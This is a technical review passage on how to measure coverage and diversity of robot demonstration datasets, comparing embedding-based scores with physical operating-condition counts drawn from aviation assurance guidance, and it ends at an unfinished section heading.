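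$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K_\sigma(x_i, x_j)\right), \qquad K_\sigma(x_i,x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

(The published definition of $K_\sigma$ also has a constant in front, but the published values fit the version without it.) The inner sum gives the share of the dataset that lies close to demonstration $i$, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets what counts as close. $H$ is 0 if all the demonstrations are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, if they lie so far apart that each is close only to itself. So $e^H$ works as an effective number of distinct demonstrations.

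Xiao and colleagues computed $H$ for 21 robot datasets with $\sigma = 0.1$. The table shows five of them, with the maximum and the effective share $e^H/n$ added.

| Dataset | Demonstrations | Maximum, $\log n$ | Published $H$ | Effective share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austin Buds | 50 | 3.912 | 3.912 | 100% |
| NYU Door Opening | 435 | 6.075 | 5.269 | 45% |
| Libero Goal | 500 | 6.215 | 6.116 | 91% |
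| Bridge | 28,935 | 10.273 | 9.912 | 70% |
| Fractal | 87,212 | 11.376 | 11.372 | 100% |

The entropy ranking of the 21 datasets mostly repeats their sizes, because the bandwidth is so narrow that almost every demonstration counts as unlike all the others. Eighteen of the datasets are within 0.1 of the maximum for their size. Austin Buds has the lowest entropy, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as limited variability, but its score is the highest that a dataset of 50 demonstrations can get. The effective share is more useful, and it confirms Xiao and colleagues' observation that NYU Door Opening contains a lot of repetition.

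Xiao and colleagues tested their representation by checking whether demonstrations of the same task end up close together. They clustered demonstrations from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, using k-means, which groups nearby vectors without using task labels. With three frames, the groups matched the tasks with an accuracy of 0.868, compared with 0.200 for the first frame alone. DINOv2 scored slightly higher than CLIP, at 0.892, and SigLIP scored lower, at 0.700. They chose CLIP because DINOv2 took more than twice as long. The test shows that the embedding separates different tasks, which is easier than separating two versions of the same task when the policy succeeds at only one.

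In their experiments with trained policies, Xiao and colleagues evaluate a second score, "learnability", which they calculate from the same embeddings and the length of the demonstrations. It predicts how much OpenVLA improves on each task after further training. Its rank correlation with the measured improvement was 0.80 across 60 task results, but only 0.26 among tasks that differ in spatial position and 0.33 among tasks that differ in the object. They point out that the tasks within these groups are so similar that even the measured improvements hardly separate them. That may be right, but CLIP distances that respond weakly to position would produce the same result. On a real robot, learnability ranked two datasets correctly, which a random guess would do half the time. These results can't validate diversity entropy, because learnability also uses the length of the demonstrations and how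 they are divided among tasks.

### Diversity and shortcuts in Open X-Embodiment

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, used separate encoders to investigate why policies trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE) generalise poorly. OXE is a collection of more than a million robot episodes, assembled from datasets that different teams recorded independently. Xing and colleagues analysed 27 of these sub-datasets. They embedded the first frame of each episode with both DINOv2 and SigLIP, joined the two vectors, and embedded the instructions with CLIP. Their diversity score for a sub-dataset $D_i$ is

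$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{u,v \sim D_i}\left[e^{-t\|u-v\|^2}\right]}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are two randomly drawn embeddings, scaled to length 1, and $t$ controls how close a pair must be to lower the score. A second score, disparity, applies the same idea to pairs from different sub-datasets, so it is high when the sub-datasets lie far apart.

Using two encoders gives some protection against the blind spots of each. If each image's SigLIP and DINOv2 vectors are scaled to equal length and joined, the cosine distance between two images is the average of their SigLIP and DINOv2 distances. Two images with a distance of 0 under SigLIP and 0.2 under DINOv2 are therefore still 0.1 apart.

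The OXE sub-datasets were much less diverse than common image and image-text datasets. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. Much of this gap comes from the exponential in the formula. With $t = 20$, the value Xing and colleagues used, a dataset whose pairs all have a cosine distance of 0.1 scores $e^4 \approx 55$, and one whose pairs all have a distance of 0.2 scores $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$. This doubling of the distance multiplies the score by 55, so the ranking of the datasets is more informative than the ratios between their scores.

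Xing and colleagues connect low diversity and high disparity to shortcut learning, in which a policy relies on something irrelevant that happened to accompany the right action in training. They demonstrated this on a real arm by fine-tuning π0 on two small datasets, each with its own camera position and instruction. When they gave the robot the second instruction with the camera in the first position, it tended to carry out the first instruction. It succeeded in only 20% of trials with swapped pairings. Success rose to 75% after they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions.

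Xing and colleagues changed the camera positions and objects directly in these experiments. The results support their account of shortcuts, but the experiments don't test whether the score from DINOv2 and SigLIP predicts a policy's success. One simulation gives a reason to doubt that it does. They increased the number of viewpoints in the training data from 2 to 10, but gave each task its own viewpoint. A small VLA called MiniVLA then failed every test with a new combination of viewpoint and object position. The policy had become worse because it could now identify the task from the viewpoint, but a score that measures only the spread of the images would probably have gone up, because the training images had become more varied.

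### Connected behavioral coverage

Neither of these scores records what the robot does between frames. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* proposes a measure that partly does, called connected behavioral coverage (CBC). It treats a dataset as a graph whose nodes are situations and whose arrows are demonstrated changes from one situation to another. A function $\phi$ assigns each observation to one of a limited number of situations. If segment $i$ of the recordings begins in situation $u_i$ and ends in $v_i$, then

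$$\mathrm{CBC} = \bigl|\{(u_i, v_i) : u_i \neq v_i\}\bigr|$$

Each arrow between situations counts once, however often it occurs. The main version uses human annotations, which define a situation as one object and its location. In the simulated packing data, a cracker box can be on the table or in one of three trays. Standard demonstrations connect these four situations with three arrows, while β-Data, the dataset the paper introduces, connects them with seven. For β-Data, one person works on the task while an adversary (a second person, or a program in simulation) keeps disturbing the scene, for example by taking out packed items.

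| Domain | CBC, standard demonstrations | CBC, β-Data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated packing | 54 | 85 |
| Real-world packing | 72 | 125 |
| LEGO disassembly | 15 | 19 |

These counts use equal recording time for both datasets within each domain. Among the 82 real-world packing situations found in both datasets, β-Data's count was still higher, at 121 against 72, so reaching more situations does not fully explain its lead.

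For simulated packing, they also calculated a version from visual features. They ran the top-camera images from the start and end of each annotated segment through a frozen image encoder and averaged the output over each image. They then grouped the resulting vectors from both datasets with k-means and used the clusters in place of the annotated situations. Both datasets reached every cluster, but β-Data had more distinct transitions between clusters. This lead grew with the number of clusters and shrank when they compared equal numbers of segments. A coverage score that checked only whether a dataset reached each cluster would have been the same for both.

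The visual version and the annotations both rank the same dataset as having more transitions, but this is weak confirmation because there are only two datasets. The annotated situations leave out the object's orientation and the rest of the scene. The visual features include the whole scene, but averaging over the image can hide a small change. The visual version also still needs annotation, since it uses the annotated segments.

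The encoder is also not clearly separate, because it comes from π0.5, the VLA that the researchers go on to train with β-Data. That training also updates π0.5's image encoder. A frozen copy stays the same between versions, so it has the practical advantages of a separate encoder. But if π0.5 already had a blind spot before this training, the measurement has it too, and the trained policy may well have kept it.

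The policy trained on β-Data succeeded in 69.7% of trials across 20 simulated tasks, compared with 54.7% for the policy trained on standard demonstrations. That fits the idea that connected data helps, but each figure comes from a single training run, and the datasets differ in other ways, such as episode length.

### Earlier evidence from software testing

The choice between internal and external measurements is older than VLAs. Software engineers have long used code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests execute. Researchers adapted the idea to neural networks with criteria such as neuron coverage, the extent to which test inputs activate a network's neurons. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) compared these internal criteria with diversity measured by a separate network. The comparison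 used four image datasets and five classifier designs, but no robots. The paper argues for an external measure because testers often lack access to a model's internals or training data, and because the outputs of an inaccurate model are unreliable.

Their separate network was VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection. Its features for $n$ test images form the rows of a matrix $V$, and the geometric diversity of the set $S$ is

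$$G(S) = \det(VV^{\top})$$

This determinant is the squared volume of the box-like shape that the $n$ feature vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 with an angle $\theta$ between them, it equals $\sin^2\theta$, which is 1 at a right angle and about 0.02 when their cosine similarity is 0.99. Two identical vectors make the determinant zero, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues remove duplicates first. It is also zero whenever there are more images than features, so it can't be used directly on a large dataset.

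The experiment used 60 random test sets of each size, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared the diversity of each set with the number of distinct faults it revealed. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and one of the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the rank correlations were between 0.25 and 0.39. Most of the correlations for the internal criteria were not statistically significant. One internal criterion reached 0.36 on CIFAR-10 with 200 images, but was close to zero with 1,000. Geometric diversity correlated with faults more consistently, though not strongly. With 60 test sets, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.5.

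A neural network's faults can't be traced to particular lines of code, so these results depend on how Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted faults. They described each image that a classifier got wrong by its VGG-16 features, its correct class and the class the classifier chose. They then clustered these images and counted each cluster as one fault. This may be circular, because VGG-16 features determined both the diversity score and most of the fault count. A test set that is spread out in VGG-16's feature space could reach more clusters whether or not those clusters correspond to different causes of error.

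Aghababaeyan and colleagues made two relevant checks. In the first, they clustered the complete test data, including the images that the classifier got right, and counted how many clusters each test set reached. This number had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults, so a wider range of images did not automatically mean more faults. But the check could easily have missed a weak correlation, because it also used 60 sets of each size. The second check depended less on VGG-16. They retrained two classifiers on 85% of the images in one cluster and tested them on the remaining 15%. The average accuracy was 67% and 69%, compared with 28% and 30% on the other clusters. Images within a cluster therefore seem to share something that matters to the classifier.

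In preliminary experiments by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, neither diversity nor internal coverage correlated significantly with the share of misclassified images. They consider that share misleading, because a hundred errors with the same cause reveal only one problem. This makes sense for finding faults, but someone who wants to know how often a robot will fail needs the failure rate, and their results give no reason to think that a diverse test set predicts it.

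Later work by the same group used geometric diversity to choose tests. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, describe a genetic algorithm that looks for a test set with both high geometric diversity and high uncertainty. They measure uncertainty for an image $x$ from the probabilities $P_c$ that the classifier assigns to each class:

$$\xi(x) = 1 - \sum_c P_c^2$$

DeepGD consistently found more faults than nine alternatives, beating the second best by up to 4 percentage points. It uses the same VGG-16 features and the same way of counting faults, so this isn't an independent replication. Classifiers also improved more when retrained with images selected by DeepGD than with those selected by the alternatives, and this evidence doesn't depend on the fault count. But DeepGD's uncertainty score comes from the classifier under test, so the results support combining a separate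 encoder with information from the model and don't show what the encoder achieves alone.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to CLIP and DINO is that their embeddings often change more with appearance than with the movement the robot needs to make. Gao and colleagues found this for SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 in the retrieval experiments described above. The same problem would also affect the shortcut experiments. Suppose the training data pairs one viewpoint with objects on the left and another with objects on the right, and the new scene shows an object on the right from the first viewpoint. If the encoder gives more weight to viewpoint than to position, the nearest training images are those with objects on the left. The new scene then counts as covered, although a policy that relies on the shortcut will wrongly reach to the left.

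An encoder's embeddings can contain the relevant information even when the distances between them hardly reflect it. When Xiao and colleagues used only the first frame, their k-means groups matched the tasks with an accuracy of 0.200, but their cross-validated accuracy was 0.828. The cross-validation presumably used a classifier trained on labelled examples. If so, the embeddings contained much of what distinguishes the tasks, but clustering them by distance did not recover it.

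One reply is to make narrower claims. A distance in DINO's space can show that a dataset lacks dark kitchens, which is useful to know even if it shows nothing about grasps. Xing and colleagues limit their claims in this way, writing that their analysis mainly measured task-irrelevant visual features and calling for better measures of factors such as object positions and possible grasps. Another reply is to use a VLA that isn't under assessment as the separate encoder, since training on robot actions improved retrieval in Gao and colleagues' experiments. This encoder would be less independent, because VLAs trained on similar demonstrations may have learned the same shortcuts.

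A measurement can also leave out views that the policy receives. The visual version of CBC uses only the top camera, but the real robots in the same study also have a camera on each wrist. If a gripper hides the edge of a box from above, two top images can look the same while the wrist images differ. Developers can fix this by embedding every camera view with the same encoder and joining the vectors. They should still examine the distances for each camera separately, because averaging the cosine distances across three views shrinks a large difference in one of them to a third.

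Results can also depend on a measure's settings. With Xing and colleagues' disparity score, changing $t$ can reverse how OXE compares with image datasets. At low values, OXE's sub-datasets appear closer together than the image datasets, because most robot recordings show similar indoor tabletops. At high values, only very close pairs matter, and the OXE sub-datasets appear further apart because they contain few near-matches to one another. Both results correctly describe the same embeddings, so publishing only one could make OXE look either unified or fragmented.

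This problem isn't specific to separate encoders, since RoboART's accuracy also depended on the number of neighbours and the size of the reference set. But a separate encoder makes it easier to deal with, because a developer can fix the settings before training the policy and keep them for every later version. It also helps to publish results across a range of settings, as Xing and colleagues do for $t$ and *Exploratory Midtraining* does for the number of clusters. A developer still has to test a policy to find the radius at which the robot's behaviour starts to change.

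## The case for stating coverage in physical conditions first

Assurance engineers, who judge whether the evidence for a system's safety is good enough to rely on, object to both kinds of encoder for the same reason. Suppose a developer reports that 95% of the reference images lie within a cosine distance of 0.10 of the training data. An assessor in a customer's kitchen can't tell from this figure whether the demonstrations included a table as low as the one there. With a tape measure and the records of the demonstrations, she could check a claim that the data contain at least 20 demonstrations in every 2 cm band of table height from 70 to 80 cm.

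On this view, a coverage claim has to trace back to written operating conditions, and distances between embeddings don't provide that link by themselves. The evidence also has to support a safety claim stated in physical terms. A manual can limit the robot to tables between 70 and 80 cm high, but an owner couldn't follow a limit stated as a cosine distance of 0.10. So the engineers write down the conditions first and count the data for each one. They can then use embeddings to measure variety within a condition, such as how many different-looking kitchens contain a 70 cm table.

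### What aviation asks of training data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked out this approach in some detail in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue came out in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It is early guidance rather than law, and it was written for aviation, but the same steps would work for a kitchen robot.

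The company seeking approval describes the conditions in which the whole system will operate. From these it derives the parameters that matter to the machine-learning component, gives each one a range, and traces it to the corresponding system-level condition if there is one. For a kitchen robot, table height and lighting would come from the system level. Other parameters arise only because the component relies on a sensor. EASA's examples are brightness, contrast and camera blur from vibration. The range of one parameter may depend on another, so a developer could allow dim light for plastic cups but not for knives. Experts then review the list for errors and omissions, including conditions that aren't naturally expressed as a number, such as the weather.

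The company also writes requirements for the data, such as where they come from, how they are labelled and whether the test set is independent of the training set. Two of the requirements are completeness (every part of the permitted conditions has data) and representativeness (the data follow the distribution expected in use). These two can conflict. If one cup in a thousand is cracked, a representative set of 5,000 demonstrations contains about five cracked cups. A developer who wants 200 has to include them at 40 times their natural rate.

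To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the range of each parameter into intervals, which together form a grid, and counting the examples in each cell. Let $P$ be the set of cells that the operating conditions permit, $n_c$ the number of demonstrations in cell $c$, and $m$ the required minimum. The counts then give a physical version of the coverage formula:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{phys}} = \frac{\bigl|\{\, c \in P : n_c \ge m \,\}\bigr|}{|P|}$$

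This formula accounts for missing combinations, unlike the per-axis count for the virtual-reality robot data. Its denominator comes from the operating conditions, so a dataset with no dark kitchens scores lower if the robot is supposed to work in the dark. DataEval's Coverage function can't detect that gap.

The grid grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five intervals each produce $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ cells, and even a dataset with a million demonstrations would leave most of them empty. A developer can set a weaker requirement, for example that every pair of values from two different parameters occurs somewhere in the data. There are only $45 \times 25 = 1{,}125$ such pairs, but the data can then miss a failure that needs three particular values at once.

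### Whether the aviation texts accept embeddings

EASA concedes in its concept paper that simple parameters may not describe images in enough detail, since nobody can codify every possible background. For such data, it points to methods that sometimes reduce the images to a low-dimensional space. These methods could include a learned encoder, though EASA does not endorse one.

One method in the paper is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. EASA expects a complete dataset to fill a plot of two or three of these directions evenly, and treats clusters and empty patches as possible signs of missing data. But PCA computes these directions from the dataset itself. If every demonstration took place in the same bright light, brightness would hardly vary, so the plot would have no axis for it and could look full. The method is therefore better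 at detecting sparse coverage of conditions in the data than a condition that is missing altogether.

A more promising idea comes from an earlier project by EASA and the company Daedalean. It treats any checking method as a function $D$ that takes a dataset and returns the probability that the dataset comes from the operating conditions. This probability has to be high for datasets that do and low for datasets that don't. The framework works with any method and any type of data, so an embedding measurement could serve as $D$. To test it, a developer could assemble some sets of photographs from permitted kitchens and others that break one condition each, such as a table 5 cm too low. The forbidden sets need to be this similar to the permitted ones because most encoders can probably tell a warehouse from a kitchen, which doesn't show that they can detect a lowered table.

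EASA also advises companies to set the requirements for a technique before choosing it, so that they don't justify the choice afterwards. Changing a threshold by hand, as Majumdar and colleagues did for one of their policies, is reasonable in research, but an assessor would want the threshold and the pass mark in writing before the first trial.

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the most extensive test of such methods for EASA, the MLEAP project. Their final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the consortium's views rather than the agency's. It lists more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. None of the methods tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all the methods needed expert analysis. The consortium got results for images and tables of numbers, but nothing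 helpful from its experiments with speech embeddings.

This is only indirect evidence about robots. The use cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of aircraft damage in photographs, and collision avoidance for drones. A failure with speech embeddings doesn't imply that DINO would fail on images of kitchens. The MLEAP consortium also doesn't judge data by written operating conditions alone. It uses those conditions to guide data collection in advance, and the trained model's behaviour to find what to correct afterwards. Using the model this way gives some support to measuring coverage with the policy's own encoder, although the consortium doesn't let it replace the written conditions.

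The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have a joint working group on an industry standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. The standard was still in preparation when EASA published the second issue of its concept paper, and EASA expected to refine its data requirements as the standard developed.

EASA has since started to turn its guidance into regulation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying it will initially limit how critical an AI system may be and will not allow continuous learning in safety-related systems. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's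 *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A June 2026 concept paper extends the work to reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", which is closer to a robot that works on its own.

None of this binds a company that makes robots for homes or factories. In the EU, such robots count as machinery. Under the original AI Act, high-risk AI in machinery had to meet both that law's requirements and the product-safety rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) describes a narrow exception for machinery in the provisional agreement of May 2026, which leaves the AI-related requirements to product-safety law, in this case the EU Machinery Regulation. The EU Council gave the amended rules final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*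 (2026). Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers start from a risk assessment that sets out the machine's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A robot manufacturer can trace a coverage claim to that written assessment.

### When an encoder needs its own evidence

Aviation engineers use a process called tool qualification to decide when to trust software that checks other software. The standard for it is DO-330 in the United States and ED-215 in Europe. A tool needs its own evidence if it replaces or shortens a required check and nobody verifies its output. A code generator can put an error into the product, while a program that checks test results can only fail to reveal one. The requirements for a checking tool can become stricter if engineers also use its result to justify skipping other checks.

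Car manufacturers follow a similar scheme in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. They ask whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error or leave one undetected, and how likely somebody is to notice. The answers determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. Level 1 tools need no qualification. A tool is at level 3 if it could hide an error and there is little reason to think anyone would catch it.

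An encoder used only to measure coverage does not affect the policy, but it can miss a gap. If the developer also uses it to select training data, it can affect the policy as well. Whether the encoder needs qualification depends on how the developer uses the result. The table applies the reasoning behind both schemes to three possible uses.

| Use of the encoder | If the encoder misses a gap | Own evidence |
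| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggest extra demonstrations, in addition to a full physical count and all planned trials | The count or the trials can still expose it | Little or none |
| Measure variety within each listed condition, and run fewer trials where variety is high | The remaining trials may expose it | Needed for each of those conditions |
| Replace the physical count and most trials with a coverage figure | Probably nobody notices until the robot fails | Needed, with the strictest requirements |

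Evidence may still be needed even with a human reviewer. A reviewer who checks the images that DataEval marks as uncovered can catch false alarms, but has no reason to open the unmarked images and so can miss false reassurance.

To qualify an encoder, a developer would first write down what it has to detect in physical terms, such as any mug whose handle points more than 45 degrees away from every demonstrated direction. The developer would then freeze everything that affects the result: the encoder's weights, the image cropping and resizing, the radius $r$ and the number of neighbours $k$. Finally, the developer would run tests with known answers, such as deleting all the demonstrations with the handle on the left and checking whether coverage falls by the expected amount.

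The evidence from these tests would hold only for the use the developer described. Passing the tests for mug handles wouldn't qualify the encoder for lighting, and the developer would have to repeat the tests after switching to a new camera or a new version of DINO. The policy's own encoder is at a disadvantage because the developer would have to qualify it again after every round of training.

EASA applies a similar principle to the environment in which a company trains its model. The company has to document how much it relies on that environment (the "credit" it seeks) and qualify the environment accordingly. This rule would also suit encoders well, since a developer may take only a few suggestions from an encoder or base the whole coverage claim on it.

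A conventional checking program usually fails because of a mistake in its code or its specification, and engineers can look for both. CLIP, however, can run exactly as its programmers intended and still give two handle directions nearly the same vector. Reviewing the code wouldn't reveal this, so most of the evidence has to come from tests.

### Distance preservation as a requirement

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a master's thesis from ETH Zürich, proposes a requirement for the encoder itself. The thesis has circulated among researchers since 2024 but has no regulatory standing. Its running example is a network that estimates an aircraft's sideways offset and heading relative to the runway from a camera image.

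One hazard described in the thesis is feature collapse, in which a network may map a new kind of input to the same embedding as a familiar one because its training did not require it to separate them. This produces a collision whenever the two inputs need different actions. Valentin therefore requires the distance between two embeddings to stay within fixed multiples of the semantic difference between the inputs.

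Valentin points out that this semantic difference is hard to define, since it can't be a difference between pixels. This difficulty is a good reason to state physical conditions first. Showing that an encoder preserves differences in handle direction requires some other way of measuring handle direction. Even a developer who prefers embeddings therefore needs a list of physical quantities to check whether the embeddings work.

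The test that Valentin suggests relies on such a quantity. The developer sorts the images by sideways offset, withholds the 10% with the largest values and the 10% with the smallest, and trains the network on the rest. The developer then finds the interval that contains the middle 98% of the network's values for the training images. At most 2% of the values for the withheld images may fall inside this interval. With 1,000 images, that is at most 4 of the 200 withheld.

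This test suits a network that has one internal value for each physical quantity. CLIP has no known coordinate for handle direction, so the test would have to use distances instead. It would also take a lot of compute for a large VLA, because the developer would have to retrain the network for every quantity on the list.

A related test in the thesis could show whether a developer can leave some cells of the grid unfilled. Valentin withholds all images that share a particular combination of two features, retrains the network, and compares its performance on the withheld images with that of a network trained on a random split. The example code allows a drop in performance of up to 10%. If a robot policy passed such a test for table height and lighting, the developer would have some reason not to fill every cell that combines the two. But a policy might not pass, since MiniVLA failed on new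 combinations of viewpoint and object position in Xing and colleagues' experiments.

### Counting object positions

Researchers who test VLAs in simulation already use a simple physical measure called trajectory coverage. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *VLATest*, knew of no coverage metric for VLAs or robotic manipulation, so they adapted one from autonomous driving. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, give the formula as

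$$\mathrm{TC} = \frac{|P_{\text{visited}}|}{|P|}$$

where $P$ is the set of small regions that make up the reachable positions on the desk, and $P_{\text{visited}}$ is the set of regions that the tests exercised. An assessor who reads that coverage is 80% can ask for a map of the other 20% and mark it on a real desk with tape.

When Wang and colleagues increased the number of tests from 10 to 1,000, coverage reached 100% on all four of their tasks, and they concluded that their test scenes were sufficient. That conclusion holds only for position, because the same 1,000 tests would still score 100% if they all used the same lighting.

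Adding other factors quickly multiplies the number of cells. Kanwal and colleagues place objects in an area of 0.45 by 0.40 units, presumably metres, which 5 cm squares would divide into 72 cells. With the study's seven objects and, say, eight orientations, there would be 4,032 combinations. The 200 test scenes they use could cover all 72 positions but at most 5% of the combinations.

Kanwal and colleagues tested four VLAs on picking up a single object in simulation and repeated each series of 200 scenes ten times. They compared random scenes with scenes chosen by a small model that learns during testing which objects, positions and orientations lead to failure. The columns for guided scenes show the best variant of their method for each measure, so the failure rate and the coverage in one row may come from different variants.

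| Policy | Failures, random scenes | Failures, guided scenes | Coverage, random scenes | Coverage, guided scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 60.0% | 82.8% | 84.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 65.3% | about 86% | about 86% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 73.7% | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 70.5% |

For GR00T-N1.6, the failure rate nearly doubled while coverage stayed at about 86%. A test set can therefore cover most of the desk and still miss the combinations of object, position and orientation in which the policy does badly. Physical coverage shows which conditions a test set includes, but it doesn't predict how often the robot will fail.

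Kanwal and colleagues also tried choosing each new scene to be as far as possible from the earlier ones, measured by the same physical features. This raised the failure rate by at most 1.5 percentage points over random scenes for any of the policies. The learned model's success shows that the physical features contained enough information to find failures, but choosing scenes by distance alone helped little. Assurance engineers therefore can't assume that distance in physical units is a better guide to failure than distance between embeddings. The advantage of physical units is that a person can read the result and see which objects and positions cause trouble.

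In the table, coverage from the random scenes was 66.8% for OpenVLA and about 86% for GR00T-N1.6, a gap far too large to be chance over ten repeats. The scene generator takes no account of the policy, so coverage of the starting positions should be about the same for all four policies. The calculation probably also includes positions that depend on what the robot does during the test, as the word "trajectory" suggests. If so, a policy that hardly moves the object gets lower coverage from equally varied tests. A developer who reports a physical measure should state whether it counts only where the object starts or everywhere it goes.

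### Objections to written lists

A list's most obvious weakness is that it contains only what its writers thought of. They may include table height and lighting but forget glass tabletops, patterned tablecloths and the reflection of a window in a steel sink. Expert review reduces omissions, but experts who have worked with the same robots are likely to overlook the same things. Images also vary in ways that have no convenient name, which is why EASA doesn't expect anyone to codify backgrounds.

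People who favour CLIP or DINO can suggest using the encoder to find factors missing from the list. A developer can take all the images in one cell of the physical grid, which agree on every listed factor, and look for those that lie far apart in DINO's embedding space. A person inspecting these images may find that half of the tabletops are glossy. If a few trials show that gloss affects the robot, the developer adds it to the list. An encoder used this way can only add conditions, so if it misses one, the developer is no worse off than with the list alone. It would be dangerous to remove a condition from the list because the embeddings are close together.

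Supporters of the policy's own encoder also object that a list treats all policies alike. A list that requires hundreds of demonstrations with bystanders would waste the time of Majumdar and colleagues, whose robot already coped well with bystanders. Assurance engineers could reply that the condition should stay on the list, but that the amount of data required should depend on the policy. A short series of trials with a bystander takes little effort and gives direct evidence that the condition is harmless for this robot.

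A physical grid requires a choice of interval widths, just as embedding coverage requires a choice of radius. With height intervals of 10 cm, the normal table in Majumdar and colleagues' trials could have fallen in the same cell as the changed one, and the changed height would have counted as covered even though their robot usually failed there. Only trials can show how narrow the intervals need to be. Still, an interval that is too wide is easier to spot than a badly chosen radius, because anyone who works with robot arms can see that 10 cm is a large height difference for a gripper.

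Instructions are harder to list than scenes. A developer can list the verbs, objects and places that the robot should understand, and count the demonstrations for each combination. But customers will phrase requests in ways that the list doesn't contain, and a small change in wording can reverse the task. A count of verbs and objects would treat "put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup" as the same combination unless the list also recorded which object goes where.

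Finally, a physical count needs records that many datasets may lack. If nobody recorded the height of the table, a developer has to estimate it from the video, and the quickest way to do that for 100,000 demonstrations is with another neural network. That network could also hide a gap in coverage, so the developer has to check its estimates. This is easier than checking distances between embeddings, because someone can measure a sample of the tables and compare the results.

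## What closeness in an embedding space guarantees about a robot's actions

Embedding coverage is based on the idea that a robot will cope with a new input if some demonstration has nearly the same embedding. Mathematics can show that the robot will do nearly the same thing in both situations, but whether that action is right in both depends on the task.

Write the policy again as $\pi(x) = h(\varphi(x))$, with an encoder $\varphi$ and an action head $h$, which here means everything after the point of measurement. The head is $L$-Lipschitz if, for any two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

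$$\|h(u) - h(v)\| \le L\,\|u - v\|$$

So $L$ limits how fast the action can change as the embedding changes. If two inputs have embeddings a distance $d$ apart, the policy's actions for them differ by at most $Ld$. Suppose the action is the position of a grasp and $L$ is 0.5 metres per unit of embedding distance. Two images whose embeddings are 0.01 apart then lead to grasps at most 0.5 cm apart.

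This bounds the policy's consistency but doesn't show that its actions are correct. A robot that always reaches for the same spot is perfectly consistent, with $L = 0$, but will miss nearly every mug.

The bound applies to Euclidean distance, but most coverage tools use cosine distance. For embeddings scaled to length 1, a cosine distance $c$ corresponds to a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{2c}$, which is much larger than $c$ when $c$ is small. A coverage radius of 0.10 in cosine distance is about 0.45 in Euclidean distance. With $L = 0.5$, the two grasps could then be 22 cm apart, so the bound is too loose to be much use at that radius.

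### When doing the same thing is wrong

Take two images of a mug, one with the handle on the left and one with it on the right. Let $a_1^*$ and $a_2^*$ be the correct grasps, a distance $D$ apart, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the policy's errors. To get from one correct grasp to the other, go from $a_1^*$ to the policy's first grasp, from there to its second grasp, and from there to $a_2^*$. By the triangle inequality, the direct route can't be longer:

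$$D \le e_1 + \|\pi(x_1) - \pi(x_2)\| + e_2 \le e_1 + Ld + e_2$$

The two errors therefore add up to at least $D - Ld$, and the larger one is at least half of that:

$$\max(e_1, e_2) \ge \frac{D - Ld}{2}$$

With $D = 8$ cm, $L = 0.5$ m per unit and $d = 0.01$, the policy misses at least one handle by 3.75 cm or more. The larger miss can be as small as 3.75 cm only if the policy aims between the two handles. If the policy reproduces a left-handle demonstration exactly, it misses the right handle by at least 7.5 cm. Yet that one demonstration is enough to cover both images at $k = 1$ and any radius above 0.01.

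$D$ has to be the smallest distance between an acceptable grasp for one image and an acceptable grasp for the other. If the robot can pick up either mug by the rim, one grasp may suit both images, in which case $D$ is zero and the collision does no harm.

The same reasoning shows what would make closeness a guarantee of success. Suppose the correct action also changes slowly, by at most $M$ metres per unit of embedding distance, and the policy's error on the nearest demonstration is $e_0$. Its error on the new input is then at most

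$$e_0 + (L + M)\,d$$

If $M$ were 0.5 and $e_0$ were 0.5 cm, the error at $d = 0.01$ would be at most 1.5 cm. But for the two mugs, the correct grasp moves 8 cm over a distance of 0.01, so $M$ is at least 8 and the limit rises to at least 9 cm. $M$ depends on the encoder and the task, not on the action head. A developer can estimate it only by checking whether close neighbours share a correct action.

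### How large L is in practice

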